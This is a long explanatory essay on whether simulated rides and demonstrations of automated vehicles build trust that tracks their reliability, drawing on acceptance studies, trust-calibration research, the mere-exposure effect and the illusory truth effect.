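# Does simulated exposure to AI systems build warranted trust?

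## Acceptance, trust and reliability: what the question asks

Simulated exposure introduces people to an AI system before they have to depend on it. Most of the experiments concern automated driving, though people also form first opinions of chatbots and other AI assistants from demonstrations and trial sessions. In the driving experiments, researchers or carmakers put volunteers in a simulator, or show them a vehicle that steers itself, and ask them before and afterwards how much they trust such vehicles and whether they would use one. The ratings often go up, but the increase alone doesn't show how much of it depends on the system working well.

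Suppose a woman takes a ten-minute simulated ride in a driverless car. The car pulls out, follows its route and parks, and afterwards she is more willing to use one. What has she learned about the car?

Tapia, Sánchez-Borda and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Perceptions and Emotional Responses to Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulated Experiences*, put 58 people in Spain through a session much like hers. The participants sat in a vibrating cockpit facing three screens and imagined that a self-driving car was taking them to a café. The ride lasted twelve minutes and covered four kilometres through town, along an interurban road and into a residential area. Afterwards they chose calmer words to go with "autonomous vehicle" than they had before. They also chose somewhat more positive words, but that shift was small enough to be chance (p = 0.099). Perhaps they learned that being driven is less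 nerve-racking than they had feared. They could not learn how often a driverless car makes mistakes, because the ride was a recorded video that would have been the same however good or bad the cars on sale were.

*Enhancing Acceptance and Trust in Automated Driving trough Virtual Experience* (2022), a simulator study from Graz, Austria, did report a rise in stated trust. The simulated car took its passengers through ten scripted scenarios, some of them alarming, and avoided a collision every time. Among the 48 people with complete answers, the average score rose from 4.58 to 4.98 on a seven-point scale. That score is the mean of answers to seven questions, including whether the person would use the system in their own car, whether they can trust it, and whether they think it is reliable. A person can change their mind about one of these without changing their view of the others.

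### Terms that questionnaires run together

Acceptance is willingness to use a system, buy it or have it deployed. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, often within the Technology Acceptance Model, a framework from the 1980s that predicts intention to use a technology from how useful and easy to use people think it is. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) added trust to that model as a separate predictor. The researchers surveyed students about voice assistants, then a representative US sample about smart technologies. In both surveys, people with more trust also had a stronger intention to use the technology. Their opinion of its usefulness and their general attitude to it mediated this link.

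Trust can increase acceptance, but the two are different. Someone who likes driving may trust a driverless car and still not want one, while someone who can no longer drive and has no bus may accept an automated shuttle despite having doubts about it. *Drive Right* (2023) studied a simulator for teaching people about autonomous vehicles. Participants saw the vehicles as less risky and more useful afterward, but their intention to use one, which was already high, did not rise.

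The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people depend on automated equipment. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Vulnerability is hard to create in a simulator because nobody can come to harm in one. A person who reports trust afterwards is therefore mostly reporting what they expect of a later ride on a real road.

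Reliance is behaviour. A driver relies on a car when she stops watching the road. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions and so delegates the task of prediction to it. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action, and trust does not always lead to action. An operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by a similar amount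 after advice from either.

Acceptance, trust and reliance all belong to the person. Reliability belongs to the system: it is the probability that the system performs as it should in a stated range of situations. Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, gives a worked example under the name of trustworthiness. A cruise control that brakes for the car ahead meets situations that call for gentle, moderate or hard braking, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It always succeeds at gentle and moderate braking and fails at hard braking one time in ten. Its reliability is then

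1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98.

The figure depends on the mix of situations as well as the brakes. If hard braking made up half of all cases, the same device would score 0.95. On a road where nobody brakes hard, it would get a perfect score. Itoh counts only the situations the device was built for, so the figure excludes those that need more braking than the device can deliver. A driver who does not know that limit may expect help beyond it.

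*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* reports that older adults judged automated vehicles to be more reliable after a 90-minute trip than they had before it, although the vehicles' reliability had not changed. The riders' new opinion may well have been more accurate, but the change in their answers cannot establish that. Reliability can also change without affecting trust. For example, a faulty software update could make a car less reliable while its owner trusts it as much as before.

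### Too much trust and too little

Calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability in each situation. An overall match is not enough, because a driver whose general confidence in Itoh's cruise control is about right may still expect too much of it when the car ahead brakes hard.

Itoh observed something similar when twelve drivers used such a device in a simulator over four days. They knew that its braking had a limit but not where the limit lay. Most of them met a long series of ordinary slowdowns, which the device handled well, and gradually began braking later themselves. In 84 trials the car ahead braked harder than the device could match, and three ended in a crash. A fourth crash happened when a driver expected the device to slow for a stationary queue, which it could not detect. Itoh suggests that the device's success in easy conditions led drivers to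 rely on it more in hard ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were so few drivers and crashes, and Itoh notes that the model behind it still lacks quantitative support.

Both too much trust and too little can cause harm. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, and they give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the equipment could have brought.

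More trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that it is good. The 0.4-point rise in Graz made people's trust more accurate if they had arrived with too little trust in automated driving, but less accurate if they had arrived with too much. Before-and-after scores can't show which happened because they don't measure how reliable the cars are.

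### Warranted trust and a test for it

Trust can also be well calibrated by luck. Suppose a man trusts any car with a handsome dashboard, and the car he buys happens to be excellent. His trust fits the car, but he would have trusted a bad car with the same dashboard just as much.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of warranted trust on this difference. It proposes that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, where trustworthiness means the system's ability to do the particular thing a person trusts it to do. The counterfactual test is whether the person's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at that task. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted, even if the system is good at the task and the person never comes to harm.

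Their example is a program with a polished interface. Polished interfaces and accurate programs tend to go together because a well-funded developer can pay for both, so a user who trusts the program for its looks will often be right. But her trust would not change if the developer made the predictions worse and kept the interface the same. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's failings cause it, and Jacovi and colleagues consider it desirable when a system cannot do its job.

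To apply this definition, researchers measure people's trust, change how good the system is, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues add that the people must have something to lose, because there is no trust to measure if an error can't have bad consequences. Many experiments don't meet this condition.

To apply this to exposure, researchers have to vary exposure and reliability separately. First, they give two groups the same number of sessions, one with a car that seldom errs and the other with a car that errs often. If both groups finish with equal trust, reliability did not affect their trust, and any gain they share is unwarranted. If people trust the less reliable car less, at least part of the trust is warranted.

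The other half of the test holds reliability fixed and varies exposure. A rise in trust is harder to interpret here, because more sessions make a car more familiar but also provide more evidence about it. A passenger who has seen a good car handle forty junctions has better grounds for trusting it than one who has seen four. The researchers therefore need to lengthen exposure to both the good car and the poor one, and compare how trust changes. If people are learning how reliable each car is, extra sessions raise trust in the good car and lower it in the poor one. If only familiarity is affecting trust, it rises by about the same amount for both. A rise for both cars that is faster for the good one suggests a mixture of learning and familiarity.

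Trust might also stay the same throughout, perhaps because people had made up their minds before they arrived, or because the sessions were too short for the difference in reliability to show. In ten minutes, even a careful observer could not tell a car that fails once in a thousand hours from one that fails once in ten thousand.

The Spanish video ride cannot pass the test, because every participant would see the same twelve-minute film whether the driverless car was the best in the world or the worst.

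### What a person can learn from each kind of exposure

Exposure includes much more than simulators, and its forms differ in how much a fully attentive person could learn from them about reliability.

Real use with consequences offers the most evidence of reliability. A commuter who lets her car drive to work every day sees how it handles the mix of traffic and weather that matters to her, on trips that nobody selected for her to see. Its errors affect her, so she has reason to notice them. But serious failures may be so rare that months of trouble-free driving leave her with little idea of how often they occur.

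In simulated use, a driver can take the controls, try things out and crash without getting hurt. In Itoh's experiment, drivers who had crashed or nearly crashed braked earlier for the next several trials, so a simulator can teach caution. But the driver is learning about a simulated system, whose programmers decided how often it fails. Her experience carries over to a real car only to the extent that both fail in the same situations.

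In a demonstration, the presenter chooses what the system does and when, even if the vehicle is real. Classen, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers*, studied 104 older drivers who rode in an automated shuttle for about ten minutes. It ran at roughly 15 miles an hour on a fixed route around a deserted bus depot, in good weather, with no other traffic, cyclists or pedestrians, while a safety operator on board explained its features. Passengers could learn from the ride that the shuttle was able to operate in these conditions, but not how it would behave at a busy crossing in the rain.

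A demonstration can reveal a system's faults, because presenters do not control everything that happens. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed 161 people before and after a test ride and found that the shuttle's abrupt braking worsened opinions of its comfort.

Seeing or hearing about a system is the most common form of exposure, and the amount people learn from it varies the most. A reader may learn more about reliability from a news report with accident figures than from any ten-minute ride. She learns almost nothing from seeing a driverless taxi pass her window every morning, except that it is there. Psychologists use the term mere exposure for repeated contact of this kind, in which people perceive a thing but get no reward, harm or information from it. People still tend to like the thing more afterward, an effect that Robert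 Zajonc's experiments in the 1960s made widely known. If some of the goodwill people feel after using a simulator comes from mere exposure, they would have felt that goodwill toward a worse car too.

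## The mere-exposure effect: experiments and explanations

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested whether people's attitude to a thing improves through mere exposure alone, which he defined as a condition that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception". Most of the ways people meet something new involve more than this. Advertisers nearly always show a product next to something attractive. Researchers who had studied contact between racial groups could not isolate the effect of contact, because the people in their studies also talked, cooperated and came to depend on one another. A friendly host on board a shuttle would likewise make it hard to isolate the effect of exposure to the shuttle.

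The first evidence came from language. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse", and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 of the pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. Similarly, students in the Midwest tended to prefer the vegetables that farms produced most. But farmers may grow a lot of corn because people like it, so Zajonc had to control frequency himself to find out whether it could cause liking.

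### Words, characters and faces

In the first experiment, 72 people individually took part in what they believed was a study of how people pronounce foreign words. The experimenter showed each person a card with a seven-letter nonsense word for about two seconds, pronounced the word, and had the person repeat it. Of the twelve words, each participant saw two once, two twice, two five times, two ten times and two 25 times, in random order, and never saw the remaining two. The experimenter then told them, falsely, that the words were Turkish adjectives, and asked them to guess whether each one meant something bad or good, on a scale from 0 to 6. On average, the more often people had seen a word, the better the meaning they guessed for it.

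This result would mean little if every participant had seen the same words at the same frequencies. If they had all seen LOKANTA 25 times and ZABULON once, they might have preferred LOKANTA because of the repetition or because it sounds nicer. A 1960 experiment by Johnson, Thomson and Frincke had this flaw, since all its participants saw "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once.

Zajonc avoided the problem with a Latin square, which rotates every item through every condition. He ran the experiment six times, with twelve people each time, and changed how often each word appeared from one run to the next, so a word that one group never saw was shown once to another group and 25 times to a third. Some words sounded better than others and got higher ratings at every frequency. But each word was used equally often at every frequency, so the sound of the words could not account for the differences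 between frequencies. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them five times or more than from people who had seen them twice or less. If exposure made no difference, the chance of all twelve coming out that way would be 1 in 4,096.

The rotation also meant that Zajonc did not need to ask for ratings beforehand. Rating a word exposes people to it, and for words in the zero condition this would have been their only exposure. With the Latin square, Zajonc could compare people who had seen a word often with people who had not seen it at all.

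A remaining objection was that participants had said the words aloud, so they might have liked the frequent ones because those had become easier to say. This had some support, since words that a separate group found easy to pronounce had also received better ratings (a correlation of 0.46). Zajonc therefore replaced the words with characters that looked Chinese, which participants only watched and could not pronounce even silently. Ratings rose with frequency again. In a third experiment, he used yearbook photographs of male students and asked participants directly how much they thought they might like each man. The result was similar.

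| Material | Average rating, never shown | Average rating, shown 25 times | Items with higher ratings at the higher frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of faces | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The middle of the scale is 3, so in all three experiments 25 short exposures moved the average opinion about one point, from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable.

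### Why the first few exposures count most

When Zajonc plotted the ratings against the logarithm of the number of exposures, they fell roughly on a straight line. Doubling the number of exposures therefore adds about the same amount to liking wherever one starts, while each single exposure adds less than the one before it. A line through the first and last ratings of the nonsense words gives an idea of the amounts:

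rating ≈ 2.56 + 0.74 × log₁₀(n + 1)

Here n is the number of exposures, and the added 1 allows for words that people have never seen. On this line the first exposure raises the rating by 0.22 and the twenty-fifth by about 0.01. For someone who has already met a word a thousand times, ten more exposures add 0.003, too little for a questionnaire to detect. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why the psychologists Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, which their participants had already met perhaps a thousand times.

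The effect should therefore be largest for things people have rarely encountered. Someone who has never seen a driverless car may like the idea slightly more after seeing a few, but someone who sees them every day has probably already had any increase in liking that exposure would bring. This assumes that exposure affects liking for cars as it does for nonsense words, which the formula cannot establish.

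### The size and shape of the effect

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. The effect appeared with many kinds of material, but exposure was associated with only about 7 per cent of the variation in liking (the square of the correlation).

A second meta-analysis, by Montoya and colleagues in 2017, looked at the shape of the curve. It drew 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with exposure and then falls, in an inverted U. The simplest equation for such a curve is

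liking = a + bn − cn²

where b and c are positive. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c) exposures and declines after that. A logarithm, by contrast, goes on rising for ever, if slowly. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures and warned that the logarithmic pattern might break down at higher numbers. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds.

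Some later experiments have found much smaller effects than the early ones. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website and showed them either two nonsense words (one was again LOKANTA) or three invented food brands. Some items appeared up to twelve times, and others twice, once or never. On a nine-point scale, people rated the more frequent word 0.13 points higher and the more frequent brand 0.09 points higher. These differences were tiny, but statistically reliable because the samples were so large. The effects may be smaller than Zajonc's full point partly because these volunteers took part online and saw fewer items fewer times. Small early studies may also have overstated the effect, as small studies tend to when journals prefer positive results.

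### Falling apprehension

Zajonc's own explanation began with animals' fear of new things, which is sensible because new things may be dangerous. If nothing bad happens when an animal meets something new, it is less wary the next time, and as its wariness fades, its attitude to the thing improves. He cited the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's account of young ravens, which fly up to a high perch when they see an unfamiliar object, stare at it for hours, and only then begin to approach.

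If this is right, people should be more aroused by a new stimulus than by a familiar one. Zajonc tested this by showing nonsense words to fifteen people while measuring the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal (the apparatus failed for one person). Their responses to a word shrank with each repetition and levelled off after seven or eight. A word first shown on the 67th trial still produced a strong response, so tiredness alone does not explain the decline.

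The evidence for fear in particular is weaker. Skin conductance also rises when people are interested or surprised, and Zajonc acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that all organisms avoid what is new. Also, if exposure only removed a negative feeling, we would expect ratings to rise only to neutral, but the averages in all three of his experiments ended above the midpoint.

Zajonc's later version of the theory, in *Mere Exposure* (2001), deals with this by proposing that the effect is a form of classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. In conditioning, an animal meets a neutral signal together with something that matters to it, and begins to respond to the signal alone. Zajonc suggested that in mere exposure, what matters is that nothing unpleasant happens. This acts as a small reward each time, and people come to associate the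 good feeling with whatever was present. He also reported that after repeated exposures, people felt better about similar stimuli they had never seen, and even about quite different ones. On this account, a harmless encounter with one driverless car might improve someone's feelings about other makes as well.

This explanation brings mere exposure close to learning from evidence. A pedestrian who has walked past a driverless taxi forty times without incident has learned a little about whether such taxis hit pedestrians. But the printed characters used in the laboratory could not hurt anyone, so seeing them repeatedly without harm was no evidence about them. People still liked the characters more after repeated exposure.

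### Processing fluency

Other psychologists looked for the cause in perception. When people see a thing repeatedly, they take it in more easily, which is called processing fluency. In the simplest version of the theory, this ease is pleasant in itself, and the pleasure improves people's opinion of whatever they are looking at. If so, people should also like things that are easy to take in for other reasons, such as a picture with sharp contrast, even if they have never seen them before. Their liking should also change whether or not anyone asks them about it.

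Bornstein and D'Agostino proposed a different version in 1994, in which ease of processing is neutral in itself and people interpret it according to the question they are asked. A person asked how much she likes a familiar character notices that it is easy to take in. If she doesn't realise that she has seen it before, she may put the ease down to liking it. If the experimenter had asked how bright the character was, she might have put the ease down to its brightness.

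This misattribution theory has several testable consequences. Repetition should raise other ratings as well as liking, and Van Dessel and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged repeated stimuli to be brighter, more typical or more likely to be true. But if people can mistake this ease for anything, then those asked which of two stimuli they *dislike* should choose the familiar one, and research reviewed in *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* found that they don't. People who realise why something feels easy should also correct for it, but the same paper cites studies in which they had the opportunity and the effect did not shrink. In the paper's own experiment, the size of the effect was related to how anxious people were and apparently not to fluency. These results point to a change in feeling, at least for the meaningless words that the experiment used.

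If misattribution were the whole explanation, there would also be no effect until someone asked for an opinion. Van Dessel and colleagues tested this with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who likes LOKANTA will sort faster when it shares a key with words like "wonderful" than when it shares one with words like "nasty". In two experiments, participants showed a slight preference for the more frequent word on this test, even if they took it before anyone had asked what they liked. Another indirect test, which measured how a glimpse of the word affected the speed of the next response, found no effect. But results from the two halves of that test agreed much less closely, so it is weaker evidence against an effect.

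### Inference from frequency

Van Dessel and colleagues favoured the explanation that people notice one thing keeps appearing and infer, perhaps without much thought, that it must be harmless, popular or good. This explanation does not rely on fear or fluency. If it is right, the effect depends on how often people believe the thing appears, and it should occur even without exposure. In an earlier set of studies, the same group told people how often they would see certain words, then measured their attitudes to the words before showing them any. The instructions alone could shift attitudes on indirect tests.

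The inference theory also implies that people have to remember which item they saw more often. In the three large experiments, the preference was reliable only among people who remembered correctly. But when the indirect tests were combined, people who thought they had seen both items equally often showed nearly as large an effect, and the data favoured no difference between the two groups, so memory may help without being essential.

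### Salience

In almost all of these experiments, the item people saw most often was mixed in with items they saw less often, so showing it more times also made it more frequent relative to the others. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argued that this relative frequency matters more than the number of exposures, because items seen more often than the rest stand out and people like items that stand out.

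Mrkva and Van Boven first looked back at experiments that had all shown certain Chinese characters nine times. On a liking scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of these characters was lower when other characters in the same slideshow appeared more often: 0.77 when the others appeared three times, 0.20 when they appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times. The researchers pointed out, however, that these figures come from separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.

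So the researchers ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure independently. Some participants saw an item nine times among items that appeared less often, and others saw an item nine times among items that appeared more often. People liked the item better when it was the more frequent one, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. In a further experiment, the researchers made items stand out by other means, and liking rose again.

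Salience also makes opinions more extreme, so that good things seem better and bad things worse. This adds to the increase in liking when people already like something and counteracts it when they dislike it. Mrkva and Van Boven use this to explain why repetition increases liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones. They found that salience accounted for more of the effect than fluency or apprehension did, though they present it as a partial explanation.

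Montoya and colleagues concluded from their 268 curves that none of the existing models fits the data adequately, and several processes may well be at work together. This disagreement matters less for the question of trust, because none of the theories gives any role to how well a thing works, beyond requiring that it do no harm while people are looking at it. They explain liking by whether the thing feels safe, is easy to process, seems popular or stands out.

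### Exposure without awareness

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people need to notice a stimulus to grow fond of it. Bornstein's meta-analysis suggested that the effect was larger when they did not. In *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) noted that nobody had compared the two conditions directly, so they showed people some stimuli for 5 milliseconds and others for 500. People could not recognise the 5-millisecond stimuli afterwards, but repeated exposure increased their liking for these more than for the stimuli they had seen clearly. This fits the misattribution theory, since people who don't know they have seen something before cannot discount how easily they take it in.

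Other researchers could not reproduce the mere-exposure effect without recognition. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no gain in liking for unrecognised stimuli. Newell and Shanks compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds and found a gain only for the longest and most frequent exposures, which people remembered best.

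In the older experiments, the brief stimuli differed from the others in duration as well as visibility. Most of these experiments also judged awareness from a memory test at the end, so a stimulus that someone had glimpsed and then forgotten would count as unseen. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) avoided both problems. The researchers showed a simple outline to one eye for a second while flashing bright patterns at the other, which usually makes a person see only the patterns. On other trials, they added the outline to the patterns so that it was visible. After every trial, participants reported whether they had seen an outline.

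More than a thousand students took part. Their liking rose slightly with the number of exposures for outlines they had consciously seen (d = 0.17, about a sixth of a standard deviation), but not for those shown without their awareness (d = 0.02). However, when de Zilva and colleagues compared the two conditions within the same people, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They repeated the procedure with faces, which usually produce a stronger effect, and concluded from both experiments that, under these conditions, exposure increases liking only when people are aware of the stimulus.

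One technique is probably not enough to settle the matter, because flashing patterns at one eye may block more of the brain's processing than a very brief exposure does.

The dispute has limited bearing on people who meet an AI system, because a passenger in a simulator knows she is looking at a driverless car. Her awareness would weaken the effect if Bornstein and D'Agostino were right, and would be no obstacle if de Zilva and colleagues were, but the gain de Zilva and colleagues measured was small.

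### Where the effect weakens or disappears

Repetition can improve people's opinion of something they start out disliking, within limits. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, showed 96 women photographs of Chinese men. They told half the women that the men were famous scholars and scientists, and the other half that the men were criminals. The women who believed they were looking at criminals gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose with exposure at the same rate as the other group's.

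Some of the women also heard a particular crime, such as arson or kidnapping, every time a face appeared. Their overall ratings barely changed with repetition. They rated the men as less good and less honest the more often the faces appeared, but also as more handsome. A bad reputation did not stop the effect, but a reminder of the crime at every exposure did, at least for judgements of character. Someone who reads about a crash each time a certain make of car comes up is in a similar position, and we shouldn't expect repetition to improve her opinion of the car.

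Repeated exposure may not always help people like things they disliked at first. Zajonc and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people saw abstract paintings that they had not liked at first, and liked them less after further viewings, although the decline was only marginally significant. *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* found a smaller effect both in people who were anxious by temperament and in those who were anxious at the time. The experiment used nonsense words, so it can only suggest how exposure might affect a nervous passenger.

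Boredom from repetition probably explains the falling side of the inverted U. Van Dessel and colleagues put the usual turning point at around ten to twenty exposures. Zajonc describes an unpublished 1953 thesis in which listeners heard sounds in unfamiliar rhythms. They found the sounds unpleasant at first, came to like them, and became indifferent with still more repetition. The turning point must depend on how much there is to notice. A car ride offers more to notice than a two-second look at a character, so the figure of ten to twenty does not transfer to rides.

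The effect may also depend on whether a stimulus appears alone or among others. Bornstein's meta-analysis found a moderate effect when experimenters mixed many stimuli in one presentation and no significant effect when they showed a single stimulus by itself. Mrkva and Van Boven regard this as support for salience, since a stimulus shown alone stands out however often it appears. Montoya and colleagues, with more data, found the inverted U under both arrangements, so the question remains open. It matters for simulators because a typical session presents one car repeatedly, with no others of its kind for comparison. If Bornstein's result holds, the mere-exposure effect is hardest to find under those conditions.

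### How repetition changes belief

Repetition can also make statements seem truer. In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to judge whether plausible statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students rated these as truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

The illusory truth effect resembles the mere-exposure effect, and processing fluency probably contributes to both. People take in a statement more easily the second time, and they treat the ease as a sign that it is true. But hearing a statement several times strengthens a belief about the world, which the person may have no feelings about, whereas someone who has seen a character 25 times likes it better without believing anything new about it. A statement also carries information, so hearing one is not mere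 exposure in Zajonc's sense.

Familiarity is a reasonable guide to truth if true statements circulate more widely than false ones, because a familiar statement is then more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. It becomes less reliable when people repeat a statement for reasons unrelated to its truth, as companies do when they advertise.

Suppose a woman thinks it as likely as not that a certain driverless car is safer than a human driver, and judges that the manufacturer would be twice as likely to announce this if it were true as if it were false. When she hears the announcement, her odds should go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. If she then hears the same announcement four more times, her odds should stay at 2:1, because the later hearings would have followed the first whether the claim was true or not. If she counted each hearing as new evidence, she would double the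 odds five times and reach 32:1, or 97 per cent. Hearing the claim from five investigators who had each examined the car's accident record could justify an increase of that kind.

Participants in these experiments don't do such calculations, and the effect of repetition is much smaller than in the example, but the error is in the same direction. A belief that grows because of repetition would have grown as much if the claim had been false, so it fails the test for warranted trust even when the claim is true.

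People may also grow more tolerant of claims that they know to be false. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, replicated an earlier finding that people condemn misinformation less after seeing it repeatedly. Judging how wrong it is to spread a falsehood is separate from believing it. If the effect extends to claims about safety, people may become less indignant about a company's exaggerations, as well as less doubtful of them, when the company repeats them often enough.

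The illusory truth effect is therefore the more direct route from repetition to trust. People can come to believe a statement such as "This car is reliable" by hearing it repeatedly. But the classic experiments used low-stakes trivia that few people had firm views about. People deciding whether to put a child in a driverless car may examine the claim more closely.

### What the participants rated

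In the mere-exposure experiments, people rated how good, pleasant or likeable something was, but a few of the experiments came closer to what researchers ask about AI systems. Zajonc describes a 1963 experiment in which Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women slides of nonsense syllables, then offered them boxes of nylon stockings branded with those syllables. Without trying on the stockings, the women tended to choose the brand they had seen more often, which is a kind of acceptance.

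The experiment with photographs of Chinese men measured something closer to trust. Zajonc and colleagues report that the women rated the men as more honest the more often they had seen them, except when they heard a man's alleged crime every time his face appeared. The men had only appeared on a screen for two seconds at a time and had done nothing honest or dishonest.

Participants could not judge how well a nonsense word performed, because it has no task to perform. Nor could experimenters make one word more reliable than another to see whether the ratings changed. A passenger who calls a car reliable after a simulated ride is making a kind of judgement that participants in these experiments were not asked to make. Mere exposure could have contributed to her judgement if liking the car led her to think better of its driving, but that link needs separate evidence.

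## How acceptance research uses simulated exposure

An automated car has a task, unlike a nonsense word, and researchers who study acceptance usually let people watch the car perform it. They give people the same questionnaire before and after a ride. If the average score rises by more than chance would easily produce, they conclude that the ride improved people's attitude.

Some acceptance researchers include a ride in their studies because most people who answer surveys about driverless cars have never been in one. Janotta's *Making emergent technologies more tangible* cites a review of 75 studies of how consumers respond to automated driving. Eight gave people a real ride and three gave them a simulated one. The other 64 were online surveys that only explained the technology. A simulator at least shows everyone the same car, which people might each imagine differently if they only read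 an explanation.

A more immersive presentation does not always give people a clearer idea of the technology. Janotta showed 103 people an automated ride through text with pictures, a film of a real ride, or virtual reality. The film gave people the most vivid mental picture of the ride, and virtual reality did no better than the text.

### Gains after a single session

In the Graz study, *Enhancing Acceptance and Trust in Automated Driving trough Virtual Experience*, 55 people completed the session. They first drove the simulator for ten minutes, then watched the car drive itself. In one scene, a passing vehicle splashed dirt on the car's sensors, and the car stayed behind slower traffic until it had cleaned them. In another, a child stepped out from between parked cars. In the last, a delivery van pulled out of roadworks, and the gap narrowed to about two metres as the car braked from 80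 to 18 km/h.

Trust rose by an average of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was 13.7 per cent among people who had never used driver-assistance systems and 3.8 per cent among those who had, and 14.5 per cent among women and 5.4 per cent among men. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. If novices do gain more trust, it may be because they have more to learn. They reported a better understanding of how the system works, while experienced users did not. But their larger gain could also come from the mere-exposure effect, which is largest for unfamiliar things, or from starting lower on the scale, which leaves more room to move up.

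In a follow-up study, also titled *Drive Right*, 36 drivers rode through countryside, a city and a motorway in virtual reality and could take the wheel whenever they liked. Trust rose from 3.12 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and perceived risk fell from 3.44 to 2.95. This time, intention to use the vehicles also rose, from 3.63 to 3.98. Before the drive, however, participants had watched a three-minute video about the levels of automation, and a researcher had told them that the simulated car was at Level 4, meaning it needs no help from a driver within the conditions it was built for. The video, the explanation and the ride could each have contributed to these changes.

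Researchers are particularly interested in older people, who may one day have to give up driving. Classen and colleagues' shuttle study is one example. Another experiment in Florida compared age groups and sexes by giving 101 drivers, about half of them 65 or over, ten minutes in a simulated car that drove itself through suburban streets. On a 100-point scale of acceptance, the women's average rose from 66.3 to 71.7, while the men's barely changed, from 68.2 to 67.8. Both groups watched the same kind of drive, so the car's performance cannot explain why only the women's average rose. The women's slightly lower starting point explains little of it.

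The Florida researchers also concluded that older drivers changed their minds the most, but their figures do not support this. Acceptance rose by 3.0 points in the older group and 4.8 in the middle-aged group, and the age groups' changes did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. The older group's gain was easier to distinguish from chance because that group had 50 people, while the middle-aged group had 17.

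The recorded ride in Spain provides limited evidence about trust because Tapia and colleagues asked about trust only after the ride. Their before-and-after measure asked people to choose words they associated with autonomous vehicles from a list. People chose more words the second time, which Tapia and colleagues interpret as a gain in knowledge, but this may also be because they had seen the list shortly before the ride. The words they chose after the ride were also calmer, but feeling calmer about a car is different from expecting it to drive well.

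Some simulator sessions do not raise acceptance overall. Tapia and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment by Payre and colleagues, who found no significant change in how acceptable participants found fully automated driving. Participants did become more interested in letting the car drive at times when they were tired or had been drinking. This distinction seems sensible, since a car that drives only moderately well may still be a better choice than a drunk driver.

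Thirty people also reported more trust and acceptance after trying a real vehicle on a German motorway. The car had Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over the driving in certain conditions, and none of them had used such a system before.

Researchers sometimes question people only after exposure, so they cannot measure any change in opinion. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, questioned people as they got off two automated shuttles in Berlin. The shuttles drove around hospital grounds at up to 12 km/h, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars, with an operator on board. The 125 respondents rated their acceptance at 1.18 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, and reported almost no fear. These opinions are favourable, but the riders may have held them before they got on.

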